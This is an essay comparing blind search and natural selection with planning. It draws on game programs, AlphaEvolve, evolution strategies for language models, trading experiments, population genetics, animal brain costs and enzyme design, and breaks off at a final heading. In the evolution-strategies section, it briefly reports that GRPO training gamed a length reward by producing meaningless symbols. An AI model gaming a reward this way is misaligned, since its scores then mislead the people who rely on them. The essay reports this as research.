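In games, researchers can switch off a program's search and leave the rest of it unchanged. The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. It combines a neural network that suggests moves and evaluates positions with a search that uses the network to explore possible continuations. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move the network rated highest. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so this gap of 2,130 implies odds of about 200,000 to one in favour of the version with search, if the scale holds at such extremes.

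Looking ahead therefore greatly strengthened a fixed network. But the network alone was still nearly as strong as the first version of AlphaGo, which rated 3,144 with search and had beaten a professional player. The network had also learned from planning. During training, it learned to predict the move that the search selected in each position, which gave the next round of search better candidate moves to start from. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes such networks as carrying out a compressed version of all their earlier searches.

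A 2024 chess experiment went further in removing search. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 10 million human games and had Stockfish evaluate the legal moves in each position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. This produced about 15 billion evaluations. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict them. It played by picking the move with the highest predicted evaluation. Against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 at fast chess, which is grandmaster level.

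In a tournament among programs, the transformer finished about 400 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it. It also had trouble finishing games, because a player that only compares evaluations can fail to make progress when every good move wins. The researchers therefore used Stockfish to choose the move in such positions. Later in 2024, Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers matched the transformer's strength with a thirtieth of the computation by giving the network a better representation of the board.

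These results show that a compact stored policy can play very well in positions that nobody has recorded, which a lookup table can't do. They don't show that a process without planning could have produced the policy, because the policy was learned from the evaluations of a program that searches. Switching off the external search may also leave some planning inside such networks. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, another chess program. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the network's best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy, and interfering with that activity made the network play worse.

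### Selection among a language model's proposals

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) combined selection with intelligent proposals. A user supplies a program to improve and a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database and shows them to a language model with their scores. The model suggests changes, and AlphaEvolve runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the database. The cycle repeats, usually building on high-scoring programs, though the database also keeps a variety of weaker ones.

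The changes are far from blind, since the language model can plan them and predict their results. In one of the paper's examples, it identifies an image-recognition network as too small, predicts that a larger one will learn more complex features, and rewrites the code accordingly. FunSearch, an earlier system from 2023 that used smaller models, needed millions of suggestions from them, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands.

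Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Its most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of numbers. The school method uses 64 multiplications, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice over takes 7 × 7, or 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 but uses complex numbers, which can include the square root of −1. Within weeks, other researchers turned this into a method that needs no complex numbers.

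The method also works when each entry is itself a grid, so it can handle grids of any size. The number of steps for an n × n grid then grows as n^2.79 instead of Strassen's n^2.81, though other methods already did much better on huge grids. Through 15 successive changes, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that uses gradient descent to search for such methods, and that program found the one with 48 multiplications. Selection, the language models and the people who wrote the initial search program all contributed to the result.

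Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to see which mattered. They showed the model the initial program every time instead of its evolved descendants, took background information out of the instructions, or used only a small language model. Each change made the results worse on the tasks they tested. This supports combining selection with intelligent proposals, but the experiments compare AlphaEvolve only with weakened versions of itself.

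Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared evolutionary systems with two much simpler methods. In repeated sampling, a language model writes many programs independently and the researchers keep the best. In sequential sampling, the model also sees a random selection of its earlier programs that ran, whether good or bad. Neither method favours the best programs when generating new ones. The researchers compared these methods mainly with ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, but used AIDE, a specialised system, for the machine-learning competitions.

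| Problems | Repeated sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system | Sequential sampling matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in mathematics ($20 each) | 4 | 6 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions (24 hours each) | 2 | 6 |
| 10 in scheduling, routing and similar (50 programs each) | 8 | 8 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine mathematical problems, probably with a smaller budget. It did much worse on one problem, fitting as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve reached 593 and none of the other methods got beyond 438. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense, so the exact scores on the mathematical problems are uncertain.

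The two studies are reasonably consistent. AlphaEvolve did worse when the language model couldn't see its earlier work, and sequential sampling generally did better than repeated sampling, where the model can't see it either. Seeing earlier attempts may therefore help more than choosing the fittest to breed from, because a planner can learn from failures that natural selection discards.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 runs of four evolutionary systems. About 30 per cent of the lines the language models added were exact copies of lines they had already deleted, and this proportion rose during nearly every run. The most common change was adjusting numerical settings, but structural changes, speed improvements and the use of outside software libraries were more likely to raise the score.

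Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numbers with a standard statistical method, using only 24 trials each. On mathematical problems, 13 of the 15 tuned programs equalled or beat the final result of the evolutionary run. For these programs, the language model had already supplied most of the useful ideas by mid-run, and a simple optimiser that does not plan could make the remaining improvements.

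Circle packing shows how little room for improvement such systems may have left. One version of the problem is to fit 26 circles of any size into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known total was 2.6340 before AlphaEvolve raised it to 2.6358, an improvement of 0.07 per cent. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that used several language models to beat AlphaEvolve's total for 32 circles by a similarly small margin. Intelligent proposals therefore found improvements where reasoning could supposedly find no more, though these are much more impressive when measured in bits than in total radius.

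### Random changes to a trained network

A second line of research trains networks by changing their parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour, without a language model to suggest the changes. Branwen's essay compares three older ways of training a controller. Evolution tries many controllers and favours those that score well. Policy-gradient methods also calculate how each parameter affected each decision, and in a 2017 comparison on Atari games they needed between a third and a tenth as much experience as evolution. PILCO, a method that builds a model of its surroundings and plans with it, can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in about 10 attempts, while policy-gradient methods can struggle to do so in 10,000. Like the planner with the battery, PILCO needs fewer trials but more computation, so much more that it can't handle tasks much harder than the pole.

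Researchers generally assumed that evolution would be hopeless for language models, which have billions of parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, found otherwise. Their method makes 30 copies of a model, adds small random changes to every parameter of each copy, and tests them all. It then updates the original by the rule

θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

where θ is the list of parameters, εₙ is the random change to copy n, Zₙ is how far that copy scored above or below average, N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step. The model moves towards the changes that helped and away from those that hurt.

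The researchers compared evolution with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods that trace how a model's parameters affect its answers. None of the three methods plans its updates, so the comparison tests whether tracing helps. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Evolution did better than both on all seven models. On the largest Qwen model tested, it raised accuracy from 31 per cent to 67, while the best reinforcement-learning result was 55. When the researchers rewarded short answers, GRPO sometimes cheated by producing meaningless symbols, but evolution didn't.

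Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight cases. The two studies overlap on Countdown, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Evolution, Qiu and colleagues | Best GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
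|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3 | 14.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

For Llama, evolution scored about the same in both studies, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from GRPO's scores. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in software, settings or testing may explain it. Evolution's better result in the earlier study depended heavily on how well GRPO performed in that particular set-up.

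Evolution also damaged the model's other abilities more than GRPO did. As the Qwen model continued training on Countdown, its performance on an unrelated test of common sense fell by about 10 per cent with evolution and stayed stable with GRPO. Evolution changed nearly every parameter and moved the model about a thousand times further from its starting point than GRPO did. Natural selection would have acted against such damage if it affected survival, but the Countdown score did not measure it.

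Thirty random changes can be enough to guide a search over billions of parameters. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that only a few directions of change matter much when a language model learns a new task, so the search is smaller than the number of parameters suggests. Blind search is still at a disadvantage when more directions matter. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) reports that, in models that control robots, GRPO's advantage over an evolution strategy grew with the number of adjustable parameters, because ranking random changes gives less information about which way to move.

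Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested a search that did not even build on earlier improvements. They made up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a trained language model, kept the 50 best and answered each question by a vote among their outputs. With equal computation for training, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution. However, answering a question took 50 times as much computation, and some of the gains came from better formatting.

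Random guessing worked only because the model had already learned so much. Gan and Isola found that the share of random changes that improve performance on a task rises with the size of the trained model, while an untrained network has almost no good solutions nearby. By the earlier measure, the guesses had to supply very few bits because training had supplied the rest. A blind method's success after training is therefore weak evidence of what it could do from scratch.

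### Traders with no intelligence

Economists have run a purer test, in which the participants know nothing. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder set up an auction where traders could call out prices at any time, and a deal took place when a buyer's price met a seller's. Each buyer had a maximum value for the goods and each seller had a cost. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved.

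Some of the traders were graduate students, and others were programs that named prices at random. Across five markets, the students averaged about 98 per cent efficiency. Random programs that could not trade at a loss averaged about 99 per cent. Without that restriction, the random programs' efficiency ranged from 49 to 90 per cent. The auction rules and the ban on losses therefore accounted for most of what looks like the traders' skill.

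A market can be fully efficient even when buyers pay too much. In an invented example, five buyers each value an item at £2, and ten sellers can each make one for £1. Each deal creates a gain of £1 whatever the price, so any five deals achieve the maximum of £5. Only half the sellers can sell, so competition should push the price down to about £1. Random sellers don't respond to competition and ask anything above £1, so the average price stays well above that.

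Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that random traders' average price comes close to the competitive price only when supply and demand are roughly mirror images of each other. They then wrote trading programs that raise or lower their profit margins a little after each price announced, and these reached the competitive price even in markets without that symmetry. In tests at IBM in 2001, improved versions of such simple programs earned more than the people they traded against.

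Cliff and Bruten's programs learn by adjusting their profit margins after hearing a price, but they don't plan. The experiments show that zero intelligence isn't enough, but they don't show that planning is needed, because feedback was sufficient in these markets. The markets were also very simple. Traders didn't have to invent a product, build a factory or guess what customers would want in ten years, and planning would probably help most with tasks like these.

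### Why firms plan

Real economies leave much of that work to firms, and firms plan. The economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets are so good at allocating resources. He answered that trading has costs, such as negotiation, risk and the chance of betrayal. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* adds an explanation based on information.

If a business owner's only feedback were whether the firm eventually went bankrupt, the owner would make millions of decisions about staff, premises and products and learn one bit at the end. The owner couldn't tell from that bit which decisions were mistakes. Selection among many firms would separate good habits from bad ones, but very slowly and at great expense. A firm that plans can use quick internal measures, such as daily customer numbers, and correct a decision within a week. Large companies now solve planning problems with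 millions of variables to schedule vehicles or run data centres. Soviet planners lacked the computers to do this for a whole economy.

Internal measures can mislead. A manager might gain customers by selling at a loss and look successful for years. The mistake eventually becomes clear when the company goes bankrupt, which is the slow outer check in Branwen's account.

DeepMind tested a similar arrangement in 2018 with a population of 30 programs that played capture the flag in teams. Each program learned quickly from points scored within a game, while a slower evolutionary process replaced programs that lost matches with altered copies of better ones. The evolutionary process also adjusted how much each kind of point counted, so that the programs didn't collect points at the expense of winning.

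Competition among firms is a weaker form of selection than this. A company can't copy itself exactly, as a program or a bacterium can, and a new division often has little in common with its parent. Branwen argues that firms therefore vary and fail without evolving much, and that, technology aside, an average company is little more efficient than one of fifty years ago. If so, the market removes the worst planners, but most improvement has to come from planners who invent something.

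### What the experimenters supplied

All the experiments are flawed because the blind search had help from human intelligence. People chose how to describe a candidate solution, which designs to allow and how to score half-finished solutions. They also chose the goal, but that isn't unfair in itself, since a human engineer also works to a specification.

Thompson first scored his circuits only by whether the output was above or below a threshold. This gave no credit for partial progress, and evolution failed. He then measured the average voltage, which rewarded very small improvements. He also had to adjust two constants so that circuits that just copied their input scored nothing, because evolution would otherwise have got stuck on them. Finding a measure that rewarded the right intermediate steps took understanding, and he warned that this can be difficult in itself.

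NASA's team used an engineer's insight about symmetry to narrow the search before it began. For the first version of the antenna, the program evolved a single arm and made four copies of it. If an arm takes 100 bits to describe, for example, four independent arms take 400, so requiring identical arms excluded all but one in 2³⁰⁰ of the possible designs.

Gideoni and colleagues measured this kind of help. ShinkaEvolve found its best known circle packing in all three runs with expert hints in its instructions, and in one of three without them. In another problem, the goal is the lowest possible bound on a quantity in wave analysis, and AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and all three of their methods then reached 0.3482. Restating the problem lowered the bound nearly 20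 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

Such help is routine. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's users typically provide the program that scores its results. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who worked with AlphaEvolve spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

Planners also use knowledge that others supply. AlphaGo Zero was given the rules of Go, and the engineers who designed NASA's conventional antenna could draw on a century of theory. A fair comparison would account for the help each side received, but nobody has a good way to measure it. Until someone does, a win for blind search shows only that it was the better method for the part of the job that people had left to it. The same is true when chemists evolve proteins in a laboratory, since they choose the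 target and set up the test. Natural selection is the major exception, because nobody chose its objective or its encoding.

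## Evidence from living things

Natural selection has worked for about four billion years, almost entirely without human help, so living things are the best evidence of what a process without plans can do. Engineers still can't match much of what it has produced. Nobody has built a machine the size of a butterfly that finds its own fuel and makes copies of itself. The microscopic worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 nerve cells, yet it can learn to avoid bacteria that make it ill, according to The New York Times (2008). Bacteria have no nerve cells, but they swim away from poisons and switch on the genes they need to digest a new food.

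Flight is harder to judge. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Alexander Kruel argues that artificial flight has never clearly surpassed natural flight, because birds and insects use less energy and manoeuvre better. A harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight and pick up its load from a mountain slope. Critics replied that size makes the comparison unfair. If an ant grew a thousand times longer and kept its proportions, its muscles would be about a million times stronger but its body a billion times heavier. If it could lift 20 times its weight before, it could now lift only a fiftieth of its weight, and it would collapse. Another critic pointed out that cars, trains and boats travel faster than animals and for longer.

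Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* adds steel, rockets, transistors and nuclear power stations to the list of human achievements. It reports that freely rotating wheels have evolved three times, including in the motor that turns a bacterium's tail. People began to accumulate scientific knowledge in earnest only about four hundred years ago, so their list is growing far faster than evolution's. Comparing achievements to date is therefore a poor guide to either ceiling, and the mechanism of natural selection is more informative.

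### How a useful gene spreads

Suppose that a mutation gives its carriers 3 per cent more offspring than everyone else. Biologists write this advantage as s = 0.03. In a population of N individuals, two standard approximations describe what happens next:

Chance that the mutation spreads to everyone ≈ 2s

Generations it takes to do so ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

In 1927 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published a formula for the chance that a beneficial mutation spreads. A new mutation begins in one individual, who may leave no offspring through bad luck. It dies out only if it dies out in every offspring's line. If p is the chance that it survives and s is its advantage in average number of offspring, then for a typical random spread of family sizes, 1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p). When s is small, p is close to 2s. Even a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage, which is large, has only about a 6 per cent chance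 of surviving.

The number of carriers grows by a fraction s each generation, so one carrier's descendants take roughly ln(N)/s generations to become a large share of the population. The last non-carriers take about as long again to disappear, which explains the time formula. With a 3 per cent advantage, the whole process takes 768 generations in a population of 100,000 and 875 in a population of 500,000. With a 1 per cent advantage in a population of a million, the estimated number of people in hunter-gatherer times, it takes 2,763 generations, or about 69,000 years at 25 years per generation.

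The population must also wait for the mutation to occur. If each letter of DNA has a one in 100 million chance of being miscopied per generation, a particular mutation occurs about once every 100 generations in a population of a million. Only 6 per cent of these mutations last, so the average wait for one that does is about 1,700 generations.

In a population of a billion with the same error rate, ten new copies of the mutation appear in every generation, and one that lasts arrives within about two generations. It then needs about 1,400 generations to spread, which takes 19 days in bacteria that divide every 20 minutes. By the same formulas, natural selection is extremely slow in people and fast in microbes.

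A commenter asked whether these figures were only a lower bound on what evolution can do, and Yudkowsky replied that they were averages, but they are averages for a single mutation. In species that reproduce sexually, many useful mutations can spread at the same time, so a whole population can adapt faster than these averages suggest.

### Designs that only work when finished

Complicated organs need many genes that work together, and this slows selection much more. Suppose gene B gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to individuals who also have gene A. If one individual in a hundred has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent, and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. Once everyone has A, B's chance rises to 10 per cent. The parts of a complex adaptation therefore tend to spread one after another, each taking something like a thousand generations, whereas a programmer can design a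 mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

If A is harmful without B, selection usually removes it before B appears. Biologists call this a fitness valley, because a lineage must get worse before it gets better. Suppose that A alone reduces its carriers' offspring by 1 per cent, while A and B together increase them by 3 per cent. With the same error rate as before, a population of a million has on average one carrier of A. B appears in a carrier about once in 100 million generations and usually dies out, so crossing the valley takes about 1.7 billion generations. A population of a trillion has about a million carriers and crosses in about 1,700 generations. If the valley has another equally harmful step, even the population of a trillion needs about 1.7 billion generations.

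Large populations can therefore cross narrow valleys by luck, but not wide ones. Natural selection has the same problem here as the reflex on a long task where mistakes show up only at the end. An engineer doesn't have this problem, because a half-built engine doesn't have to outcompete a finished one. This is the clearest advantage planning has over natural selection, though the engineer still has to predict correctly that something better lies on the other side of the valley.

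### What it costs to be clever

Selection has produced little foresight, which is odd if foresight is so useful. The evolutionary biologist Tadeusz Kawecki asks why most animals have "remained dumb" if it is so great to be smart. One answer is that brains have drawbacks. The human brain uses 20 per cent of the energy the body burns at rest, and human babies are helpless for years while they learn.

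Mery and Kawecki bred fruit flies to learn faster and measured the disadvantages. They offered flies orange and pineapple jelly, with bitter quinine in one, and gave them three hours to find out which. They then offered both jellies without quinine and kept only the eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They put the quinine in the other flavour for the next generation, so an inborn dislike of orange did not help. Within 15 generations, flies needed less than an hour to learn what had taken their ancestors many hours.

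Mery and Kawecki (2003) reported in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* that the fast learners' larvae competed worse than those of ordinary flies when mixed with larvae of another strain and given very little yeast. The New York Times gave survival as about half for the fast learners and 80 per cent for ordinary flies in the same test, though these figures may be shares of all the survivors rather than survival rates. The trade-off also appeared in reverse when Kawecki's group kept flies on poor food for 30 generations. The flies became better at growing on it and worse at learning.

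Learning ability and long life conflicted in a similar way. According to *Learning ability and longevity* (2008), flies bred for learning had lives 15 per cent shorter on average than other flies. Flies bred for long life were almost 40 per cent worse at learning when young, although this difference disappeared with age. Learning itself also seems to do harm. In another experiment, Kawecki's group trained some fast-learning flies to associate a smell with violent shaking. The trained flies died about 20 per cent faster than untrained flies with the same genes.

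Breeding guppies for larger brains involves a trade-off. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for brains that were large or small for their bodies. After a few generations, brain size differed by up to 14 per cent, and the large-brained fish had smaller guts. To see how brain size affected ageing, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept 60 of the fish in separate tanks with plenty of food until they died. The large-brained fish lived for 1,044 days on average, 18 per cent less than the small-brained fish, which lived for 1,274.

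Those tanks contained no predators, so the guppies had little opportunity to benefit enough from large brains to offset the disadvantages. In an earlier experiment, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015, *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*) put guppies in artificial streams with pike cichlids, which eat them. Over five months, large-brained females had 13.5 per cent higher survival than small-brained females. Brain size made no detectable difference to male survival.

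Other studies suggest the trade-off is less universal. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred for fast learning. They lived as long as ordinary wasps, and the researchers found no loss in fertility, size or fat reserves. The only sign of a drawback was that the ability faded slowly once the researchers stopped selecting for it. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports a later test in which guppies with bigger brains didn't learn in a different way. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, quoted in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, was wary of extending the guppy results to other animals and wanted similar work on mammals such as mice.

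Goncerzewicz, Bonda-Ostaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*, studied mice from lines bred for high or low energy use at rest. The high-energy mice did better on cognitive tests. Their hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, was no larger, but its cells were more tightly packed and had more of an enzyme that indicates how much energy they use. Measuring brain size alone can therefore miss much of the energy a brain uses.

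The benefits are just as uneven outside the laboratory. Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, collected 45 studies that tested individual animals and then recorded how well they survived or reproduced. More than 70 per cent of the 211 relationships in these studies were not statistically significant. Most of the rest favoured the cleverer animals. The review doesn't show that cleverness is usually useless, because small studies miss small effects. The most useful abilities may also have already spread to every member of a species, which would leave no differences to measure.

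Reuven Dukas, a biologist who studies insect learning, thinks learning helps an animal only when it needs information specific to a time and place. A bee that feeds on one kind of flower can rely on inborn cues, while a bee that visits many kinds benefits more from learning. In one study, bumblebee colonies that learned quickly collected up to 40 per cent more nectar than slow learners.

All these experiments concern learning or brain size, and a fly that associates oranges with bitterness isn't necessarily planning. They are relevant because a planner needs nervous tissue and a way to learn how the world works. Planning presumably places at least as great a burden on an animal, and possibly a much greater one.

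### Smaller brains, or none

In some lineages, selection removed nervous tissue because its drawbacks clearly outweighed its benefits. Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being Simple* (2026) describes *Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives inside crabs. Its larva uses a small brain to find a crab and choose where to attach. It then injects a mass of cells into the crab, leaves the brain behind and grows into something like a root system with reproductive organs. Its ancestors were ordinary barnacles that kept their brains for life.

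Myxozoans, microscopic parasites whose ancestors resembled jellyfish, lost many of their nerve genes. Clams and oysters have no head, though they descend from snail-like animals that had one. Koalas have smaller and smoother brains than their relatives, apparently because eucalyptus leaves supply little energy and eating them requires few decisions. Sea squirts digest much of their larval brain when they settle down but then grow a larger one, contrary to the popular story that they never replace it.

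The brains of some shrews, stoats and moles shrink by up to a quarter every autumn and grow back in spring. The shrinkage makes the animals less capable but reduces the food they need in winter.

Cleverness can also harm an animal by changing how it behaves. Psychologists at the University of Exeter tested how quickly pheasant chicks could unlearn an association that no longer held. Chicks that unlearned it faster were less likely to survive after release, probably because they lived on estates with reliable feeders, where a chick that kept returning to one feeder met fewer predators than one that explored.

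These cases show that selection does not always move towards intelligence. Most of the animals that lost nervous tissue had moved into a host, settled on the sea floor or come to depend on one food, so they faced fewer decisions. A stored policy was then enough, and it required less energy.

### Is human-level intelligence rare?

In a 1995 debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan about the search for intelligent life on other planets, the biologist Ernst Mayr argued that human-level intelligence must be extremely rare, because selection doesn't generally favour it. Sagan thought that selection does favour intelligence, and that some of the galaxy's many planets should therefore have civilisations with radio. Mayr thought it better to be stupid than smart, judging by how long a lineage survives. Bacteria have survived every planetary catastrophe so far, while humans have invented weapons that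 could wipe out their own species.

In *The Astrobiological Cat*, Slijepcevic rejects Mayr's claim, arguing that bacteria are not stupid. There are about 10³⁰ of them, they exchange genes across the planet, and together they regulate the carbon and nitrogen cycles. He calls this intelligence, by which he means integrated problem solving. This reply uses a different definition of intelligence but doesn't dispute the facts. If intelligence requires an intention and a plan, nothing he describes is intelligent, and his examples are strong evidence of how much a process can do without planning.

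A better reply to Mayr is that several of the abilities behind human intelligence have evolved more than once. Mayr regarded eyes as fairly probable because they had evolved perhaps 40 times. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, apply similar reasoning to minds. Crows use tools, and wolves, dogs, monkeys and apes follow another animal's gaze. The octopus also uses tools, although its last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny and quite unintelligent sea worm. A large brain doesn't seem to require a rich social life either. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* argues that in animals that learn alone, by trial and error, the complexity of their surroundings and the food available limit brain size.

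Convergence partly supports Sagan, because it suggests that moderately clever animals, such as crows and octopuses, are a fairly common product of selection. But as far as anyone knows, the step from using tools to building a technological civilisation has happened only once.

### The hard-steps argument

One event can't reveal how probable it was. The physicist Brandon Carter nevertheless argued in 1983 that its date contains a clue:

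1. People appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, roughly halfway through the Sun's stable life of 10 billion years.
2. If evolution typically needed far less than 10 billion years to produce intelligent observers, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth.
3. If it typically needed about 10 billion years, that would be a strange coincidence, because mutation and the burning of the Sun have nothing directly to do with each other.
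4. It therefore typically needs far longer. On nearly every suitable planet it doesn't finish in time, and on the few where it does, it tends to finish late.

Carter explained the slowness by "hard steps", essential changes that are unlikely to happen in the time available. If there are n of them, the chance of completing them all by time t grows as tⁿ. Among planets that succeed, the last step then comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the available time, which is halfway for one step, two-thirds for two and five-sixths for five. Carter therefore settled at first on one or two steps, the genetic code and some final advance in the brain.

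In later models, life on Earth lasts only another 1 to 1.9 billion years, which means people arrived 70 to 80 per cent of the way through the period when the Earth can support life. Such a late arrival is consistent with more steps, and Carter revised his count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Popular candidates now include the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and human beings. They are spaced fairly evenly through the Earth's history, as the model predicts.

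Mills and colleagues dispute the assumption that people would have evolved early if their evolution were easy. The early Earth's air had almost no oxygen, so large animals couldn't have lived there, however readily they might otherwise have evolved. On this account, people appeared late because the planet took that long to become habitable for them.

They give other reasons why an event might look unique. Other instances may have died out and left no trace. Biologists long thought that complex cells had captured photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into permanent parts only once, an event that led to half a million species of land plants. Then they recognised that an amoeba had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Biologists have found only three species of this amoeba, and if all three had died out long ago, nobody would know about them. Or whatever comes first may occupy the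 available space and prevent a second attempt, as people may have done to the Neanderthals.

Mills and colleagues claim only to have given geologists a testable alternative to Carter's view, not to have refuted it. The dispute is about how easily natural selection produces planners like us. It affects the reachable ceiling of natural selection if we credit selection with its products, but it doesn't bear on how well those planners perform once they exist.

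### Why rarity is weak evidence about designers

In the discussion under *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a commenter argued that only a few tens of species have developed intelligence, which suggests that it generally takes a lot of resources. An opponent replied that natural selection optimises for reproduction, not intelligence. It usually keeps only as much of a trait as justifies the energy used, and it has produced no equivalent of the Saturn V rocket because a rocket would not have helped any organism leave more descendants.

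This reply is not quite complete, because no sensible designer wants unlimited intelligence either. Intelligence takes resources whatever the goal, so a system built to make paperclips should acquire only as much as helps it make paperclips. But designers face very different trade-offs from a guppy. The human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 per cent of the resting body's energy, all of which must come from food. A 100-megawatt data centre uses five million times as much power. An animal's brain must also fit through the birth canal, start to give a net benefit within one lifetime and learn nearly everything afresh, whereas engineers can copy a finished program with everything it has learned.

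Kruel accepted that intelligence has advantages, such as thinking ahead, jumping over fitness gaps and borrowing solutions from others. He doubted that these help much when nobody knows what there is to discover, since intelligence and natural selection then both rely on luck. His example of how far luck can go was altruism, which natural selection produced even though it benefits others and disadvantages the individual. Critics answered that much altruism is less puzzling than it looks, since helping relatives spreads shared genes and being nice to other people often benefits the helper too.

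Another critic pointed out that more innovation happens where there are more scientists, with higher IQs and more time for research. More scientists would also make more discoveries by luck, so their number isn't decisive. The effect of ability is better evidence against Kruel, because people who reason well wouldn't make more discoveries than others by luck alone.

The rarity of planning among species shows that it is seldom worthwhile for animals, given the resources they have. We can't infer from this what designers with different resources and goals could achieve.

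### Proteins: breeding against design

Comparisons between engineers and natural selection nearly always fail because the two pursue different goals. Protein chemistry comes closest to avoiding this problem. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for directed evolution, in which chemists make thousands of random variants of a gene, test the resulting proteins, keep the best and repeat. Other chemists design proteins for the same jobs by calculating which structure should work.

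The Kemp elimination has become a standard test reaction because biologists know of no natural enzyme that evolved to speed it up. Chemists measure an enzyme by its catalytic efficiency, or how fast it works when the starting material is scarce. In 2008 Daniela Röthlisberger, David Baker and colleagues designed enzymes for the reaction by computer. These enzymes were weak, but directed evolution improved one more than 200-fold, to an efficiency of about 2,600 per molar per second. In 2013 Donald Hilvert's group reported that 17 rounds of evolution had raised another designed enzyme's efficiency to about 230,000.

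In 2025 Dina Listov, Sarel Fleishman and colleagues published enzymes that they had designed entirely by computer, without breeding them afterwards. For years before that, it had seemed that design could provide a rough first version but only blind variation and testing could make it good. The best of the initial designs had an efficiency of 12,700, and a further designed change raised this above 100,000, within a factor of about two of the evolved enzyme's efficiency. Its top speed was further behind, at about 30 reactions per second for each molecule compared with about 700.

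| Enzyme for the Kemp elimination | Method | Efficiency (per molar per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | computer design, then evolution | 2,600 |
| 2013 | computer design, then 17 rounds of evolution | 230,000 |
| 2025, initial design | computer design alone | 12,700 |
| 2025, after another designed change | computer design alone | over 100,000 |

Machine learning can also guide directed evolution. The ordinary method often changes one position in a protein at a time and keeps the best change, so it gets stuck at a fitness valley when two changes help only together. In 2021 Bruce Wittmann, Yisong Yue and Arnold compared methods on a protein with four variable positions. It has 160,000 possible variants, and earlier researchers had measured nearly all of them. A program that learned from a sample of variants and predicted the rest found the best one up to 81 times as often as step-by-step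 evolution did.

In 2025 Jason Yang, Arnold and colleagues used a similar method on a real enzyme with five interacting positions, which allow 3.2 million variants. After each round of tests, a program predicted which untested variants were most promising. Three rounds raised the yield of the product they wanted from 12 to 93 per cent.

Prediction thus helps most where partial successes don't lead to the best design, as the battery example suggests. But these examples mix intelligent and blind optimisation. Chemists choose the protein from which directed evolution starts, and Listov and colleagues assembled their designs from fragments of natural proteins, so natural selection had already produced part of the solution. The clearest trend is that chemists need fewer blind trials as their predictions improve.

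### Does evolution learn?

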